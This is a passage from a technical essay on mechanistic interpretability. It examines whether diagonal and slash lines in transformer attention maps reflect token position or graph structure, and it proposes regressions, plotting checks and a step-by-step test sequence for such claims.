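This may explain the skewed line sink, but it doesn't fit the examples that Guan and colleagues highlighted. Their illustrated prompt is nested, and they describe first-order nodes as standing out from the second-order nodes around them, which makes sense only if the two are interleaved. A line between groups would therefore lie 9 places from the main diagonal. Each highlighted map covers only one group, so its lines can be at most 8 places from the diagonal, and a line 9 places away could appear only in their larger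 maps.

The text between the nodes suggests another positional explanation. The axes of the maps count only nodes, whereas the illustrated prompt also contains the word "link", brackets and commas. If each of these takes one token, the distances within a group are

```
child c to its parent:          2c + 1 tokens
siblings m places apart:        2m tokens
same place in the next group:   20 tokens
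```

A head that attends four tokens back would then produce a line at offset 2 among siblings. Cheng and colleagues found a few heads with lines at this distance in other models. Such a head would never reach the parent, which is always an odd number of tokens away. Adding a second comma between siblings would test whether these lines come from attending a fixed number of tokens back. Siblings at offset m would then be 3m tokens apart, so the line from a head that attends four tokens back would disappear, and the line from one that attends six tokens back would move from offset 3 to offset 2.

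The shuffle that Guan and colleagues applied also supports the positional explanation. It puts each parent's children in random order, so on average every pair of sibling slots is equally closely related in the graph. A diagonal at offset m in one of the highlighted maps has 9 − m cells, only one of which joins a child to its parent. If the maps average many evenly shuffled samples, as their captions suggest, a diagonal that is brighter than its neighbours along its whole length must come from the slots, not the graph.

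### Splitting attention into position, column and link effects

Researchers can also separate position from content without reordering the input. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the vector at position t of text c into four parts:

```
h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)
```

Here μ is the mean over all texts and positions. The positional part, pos(t), is the mean at position t minus μ, and ctx(c) is the mean for text c minus μ. The residual is whatever remains. Suppose the vectors are single numbers and two texts have the values 1, 2, 6 and 5, 6, 4. The overall mean is 4. The third position averages 5 and the first text averages 3, so the 6 in the first text splits into 4 + 1 − 1 + 2.

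Song and Zhong split each token's vector into a positional part and a content part, which combines their ctx and resid terms. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so it splits into products of these parts. The product of two positional parts is the same for every text and can produce a fixed line in the attention map, while the product of two content parts changes with the text. In GPT-2's induction heads, Song and Zhong found that content products account for attention to identical tokens and to the tokens after them, while positional products account for attention to neighbouring tokens.

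In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part of the attention score peaks at the token's own position for over 80% of positions. The positional vectors change smoothly, so nearby positions also score highly and produce a band along the diagonal. This smoothness depends on the training data. When Song and Zhong trained small transformers on addition problems, the positional pattern broke into irregular patches. Prompts that describe graphs also have a rigid format, so a model trained on them might show positional effects that don't look like a line.

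The method understates position in models with RoPE, which adds position to the queries and keys inside each head, after the point at which Song and Zhong measure the vectors. The positional part had a relative size of 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and only 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, but the lower figures don't mean that Llama 2 ignores position.

A positional kernel describes the effect of position on the weights themselves. It is the row of attention that a head would produce if every token had the same content:

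```
weight:   αⱼ ∝ exp(positional part of score) · exp(content part of score)
kernel:   kⱼ = softmax(positional part of score)
```

In this example, position favours the nearest of three tokens and content favours the furthest:

| Token | Positional part | Content part | Kernel | Actual weight | Weight ÷ kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest | 0 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 4.7 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
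| Nearest | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.6 |

For GPT-2, averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts gives a stable estimate of its positional kernel (how its attention varies with position). GPT-2's known induction heads have nearly even kernels, as expected of heads that match content. With RoPE, the kernel depends on the query and the key, so the method works best when queries and keys vary little.

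To look for links as well, a researcher can fit all the effects together. The logarithm of a weight equals its score minus a constant for the row, so effects that add up in the scores still add up in the logarithms:

```
log αᵢⱼ = rowᵢ + columnⱼ + offset(i − j) + β · linkᵢⱼ + error
```

The column term accounts for sinks and other widely attended tokens, much as the average product correction does for protein maps. The offset term accounts for diagonals, which that correction barely changes. The coefficient β then measures the link effect.

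### An apparent link effect that disappears

The numbers below are invented. They give the scores of eight pairs of nodes, without row or column effects.

| Offset | Linked? | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 5, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 1 | No | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | No | 0, 2, 1 | 1 |

Linked pairs average 3.25 and unlinked pairs 1.75, so attention seems to favour links. Least-squares regression gives

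```
link only:          score = 1.75 + 1.5 · link
link and offset:    score = 4 − 3 · far + 0 · link
```

where "far" is one for pairs at offset 3. The apparent effect of 1.5 came entirely from the fact that most linked pairs were close together. The link alone explains 20% of the variation in the scores, and the offset explains 82%. If the linked pair at offset 3 had scored 3 instead of 1, the second regression would have given a link effect of 1.0, because that pair would have stood out from others at the same distance.

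Correcting for distance works only if some linked pairs are far apart and some unlinked pairs are close. It is also not enough when every sample has the same layout. In Chen and colleagues' prompts, the slot numbers of two nodes determine whether they are linked, so a head that had learned particular pairs of slots would show a link effect even after the correction. Changing the order between samples removes this shortcut.

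The attention weights in each row sum to 1, so the cells are not independent observations. Repeating the regression with links from many other graphs, laid out in the same way, would show how large β gets by chance.

### Measuring how diagonal a map is

A single number for "diagonality" can't replace these tests. Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, proposed a measure based on how far each row's attention lies from the main diagonal. For row i of a map with n columns, they define

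```
centrality:  Cᵢ = 1 − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ |i − j| / max(|i − 1|, ..., |i − n|)
```

Each row of the attention map has a value of one if the token attends only to itself and zero if all its attention goes to the furthest token. Diagonality is the average of these values over the rows.

In a 12-layer speech recogniser, diagonality averaged 0.575 in the lowest layer and 0.925 in the highest. The researchers then trained models with feed-forward layers in place of the upper attention layers. Replacing the top two raised the character error rate on one test from 3.5% to only 3.6%, while replacing the top six raised it to 4.2%. This supports the idea that attention along the main diagonal adds little. But layers 7 and 8 in the original model had a diagonality of 0.843, slightly higher than layer 11's 0.832, so the score alone would not have identified which layers the model could do without.

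The measure uses only the average distance from the main diagonal, so it misses most of the distinctions that matter here. These are the values for the middle row of a 101-token map without a causal mask:

| Attention from token 51 | Centrality |
|---|---|
| All to itself | 1.00 |
| All to the previous token | 0.98 |
| All to the token 10 places back | 0.80 |
| Half to itself, half to the token 20 places back | 0.80 |
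| Even over all tokens | 0.50 |

A head that moves no information between tokens gets almost the same diagonality score as one that copies from the previous token, and a sharp off-centre line can score the same as two separate lines. Low scores are also misleading, because evenly spread attention averages about 0.56 over all the rows of a long map. The speech model's lowest layer, at 0.575, was therefore barely more diagonal than evenly spread attention. The slash score at every offset is more informative because it shows where the lines are.

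### How plots create or hide lines

Some lines result from the way researchers prepare a heatmap, and some real lines disappear for the same reason.

- Averaging over heads and layers mixes different patterns. If half the heads attend to the first token and half to the previous one, the mean map shows a column and a diagonal that no single head combines. A line in one head out of 1,000 almost vanishes.
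- Logarithmic colours turn ratios into equal steps. On a scale from 0.0001 to 1, a weight of 0.01 sits halfway up, although it is only 1% of the row. Taking logarithms before averaging has the opposite effect on specialised heads. If one head gives a cell 0.9 and nine give it 0.001, the ordinary mean is 0.091, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to 0.002.
- The causal mask favours early columns. In a 73-token map with even attention, visible cells average 0.067 in the first column and 0.014 in the last. Lines close to the diagonal also look brighter, with an average of 0.054 at offset 1 and 0.018 at offset 40. Multiplying row i by i removes this effect.
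- Searching for the best head inflates its score. If the scores of 1,024 unrelated heads follow a bell curve, the best will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Testing the chosen head on new graphs corrects for luck. It doesn't rule out a positional head, which will match again if the new graphs have the same layout.
- Thresholds can create patterns. Keeping a fixed number of the largest cells always produces something that looks like a graph, even from noise.
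- Items of different lengths blur lines. If three nodes have descriptions of 5, 9 and 7 tokens, "the next node" is not a fixed number of tokens away. A head that follows whole nodes looks blurred on a map of tokens, and a head with a fixed token offset looks blurred on a map of nodes.

*Attention Mechanisms Perspective* reports averaging the scores and scaling them logarithmically. Plain logarithms of weights below one would be negative, but the colour scale of the paper's full WikiCS map starts at zero. The logarithm of one plus the weight would fit that scale. For weights as small as those on the map, though, it almost equals the weight and would hardly change the picture. The averaging is therefore the more serious problem for interpreting the skewed line.

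The number of slash-dominant heads depends on the rule as well as the threshold. Where Cheng and colleagues use an average, Du and colleagues require most individual cells on the line to be close to one:

```
share of cells at offset Δ with weight ≥ 1 − ε   must be at least   1 − η
```

With ε and η both set to 0.1, the second definition requires an average of at least 0.81. The Llama3-8B head with an average of 0.516 fails it but easily passes the first definition. The second definition excludes heads that attend to the previous token only at certain words, and these may be the heads that respond most to content.

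### A test sequence for a new heatmap

The tests are most useful in an order that rules out the cheap explanations first.

1. Plot each head separately on a plain scale and compare the line with even attention. If a few heads produce it, the remaining tests should target those heads. If it appears only in an average or only on a logarithmic scale, it may be too weak to matter.
2. Replace the content with random tokens of the same length. A line that stays needs no grammar or graph to produce it. If the line goes, the head needs meaningful or repeated content.
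3. Reorder the input without changing the links. If the line stays in the same cells, it reflects position. If the bright cells move with the nodes, the head follows content or links. If both happen in part, a regression can estimate the share of each.
4. Change the links and leave everything else in place. Attention that follows the new links is evidence of structure, while attention that stays with the same tokens reflects their content. Edge lists complicate this step because they express links by repeating names. A head that only matches names would also respond, so the test should include nodes that are connected through a third node and never appear in the same edge.
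5. Remove or alter the line and measure the model's answers. If they get worse in a way that removing a similar amount of other attention does not explain, the model uses the line. If nothing changes, the line may be idle, or other heads may compensate.

The last step is to test the line itself. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026), in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to convert one sequence of up and down steps into another. As the output progressed, attention moved from one down step to the next, with almost none on up steps. When the researchers blocked attention to the up steps, accuracy hardly fell. This confirms that the model could do without the dark cells in its maps, but they left the bright cells in place and so didn't test them. A simple classifier could also recover the height of the path from the model's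 vectors with 84% accuracy. The researchers then derived an algorithm from the patterns and proved it correct, but the proof doesn't show that the model follows it exactly.

No published claim about stripes has gone through the whole sequence. The table shows the nearest evidence at steps 2 to 5.

| Claim | Random or replaced content | New order or distance | Changed links | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
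| Position draws short-range lines (Cheng and colleagues) | Passed: most lines stay | Not tested on graphs | Not applicable | Passed for the encoding: disabling high frequencies erases several lines |
| Induction heads match repeats (Olsson and colleagues; Bajaj and colleagues) | Passed: they work on repeated random tokens | Passed in effect: their target depends on where the earlier copy is | Not applicable | Passed: removing the heads usually reduces copying |
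| BERT heads follow grammar (Clark and colleagues) | None | Partial: some heads beat the fixed-offset rule | None | Mixed for similar heads in GPT-2 |
| Attention finds protein contacts (Rao and colleagues) | Position ruled out, but most contacts are lost when the letters change | Passed: precision survives up to 64 inserted amino acids | None | None |
| The skewed line reflects paths in the graph (*Attention Mechanisms Perspective*) | None | Shuffled siblings point to position | Average attention to the centre hardly changes, but the line has no separate test | Hiding siblings from each other did not lower accuracy on WikiCS |
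| The sawtooth reflects the graph (*SLASH the Sink*) | None | Accuracy gains persist with ungrouped edges, but the maps have no such test | None | Mixed: strengthening the selected heads alone helped Llama and harmed Qwen |
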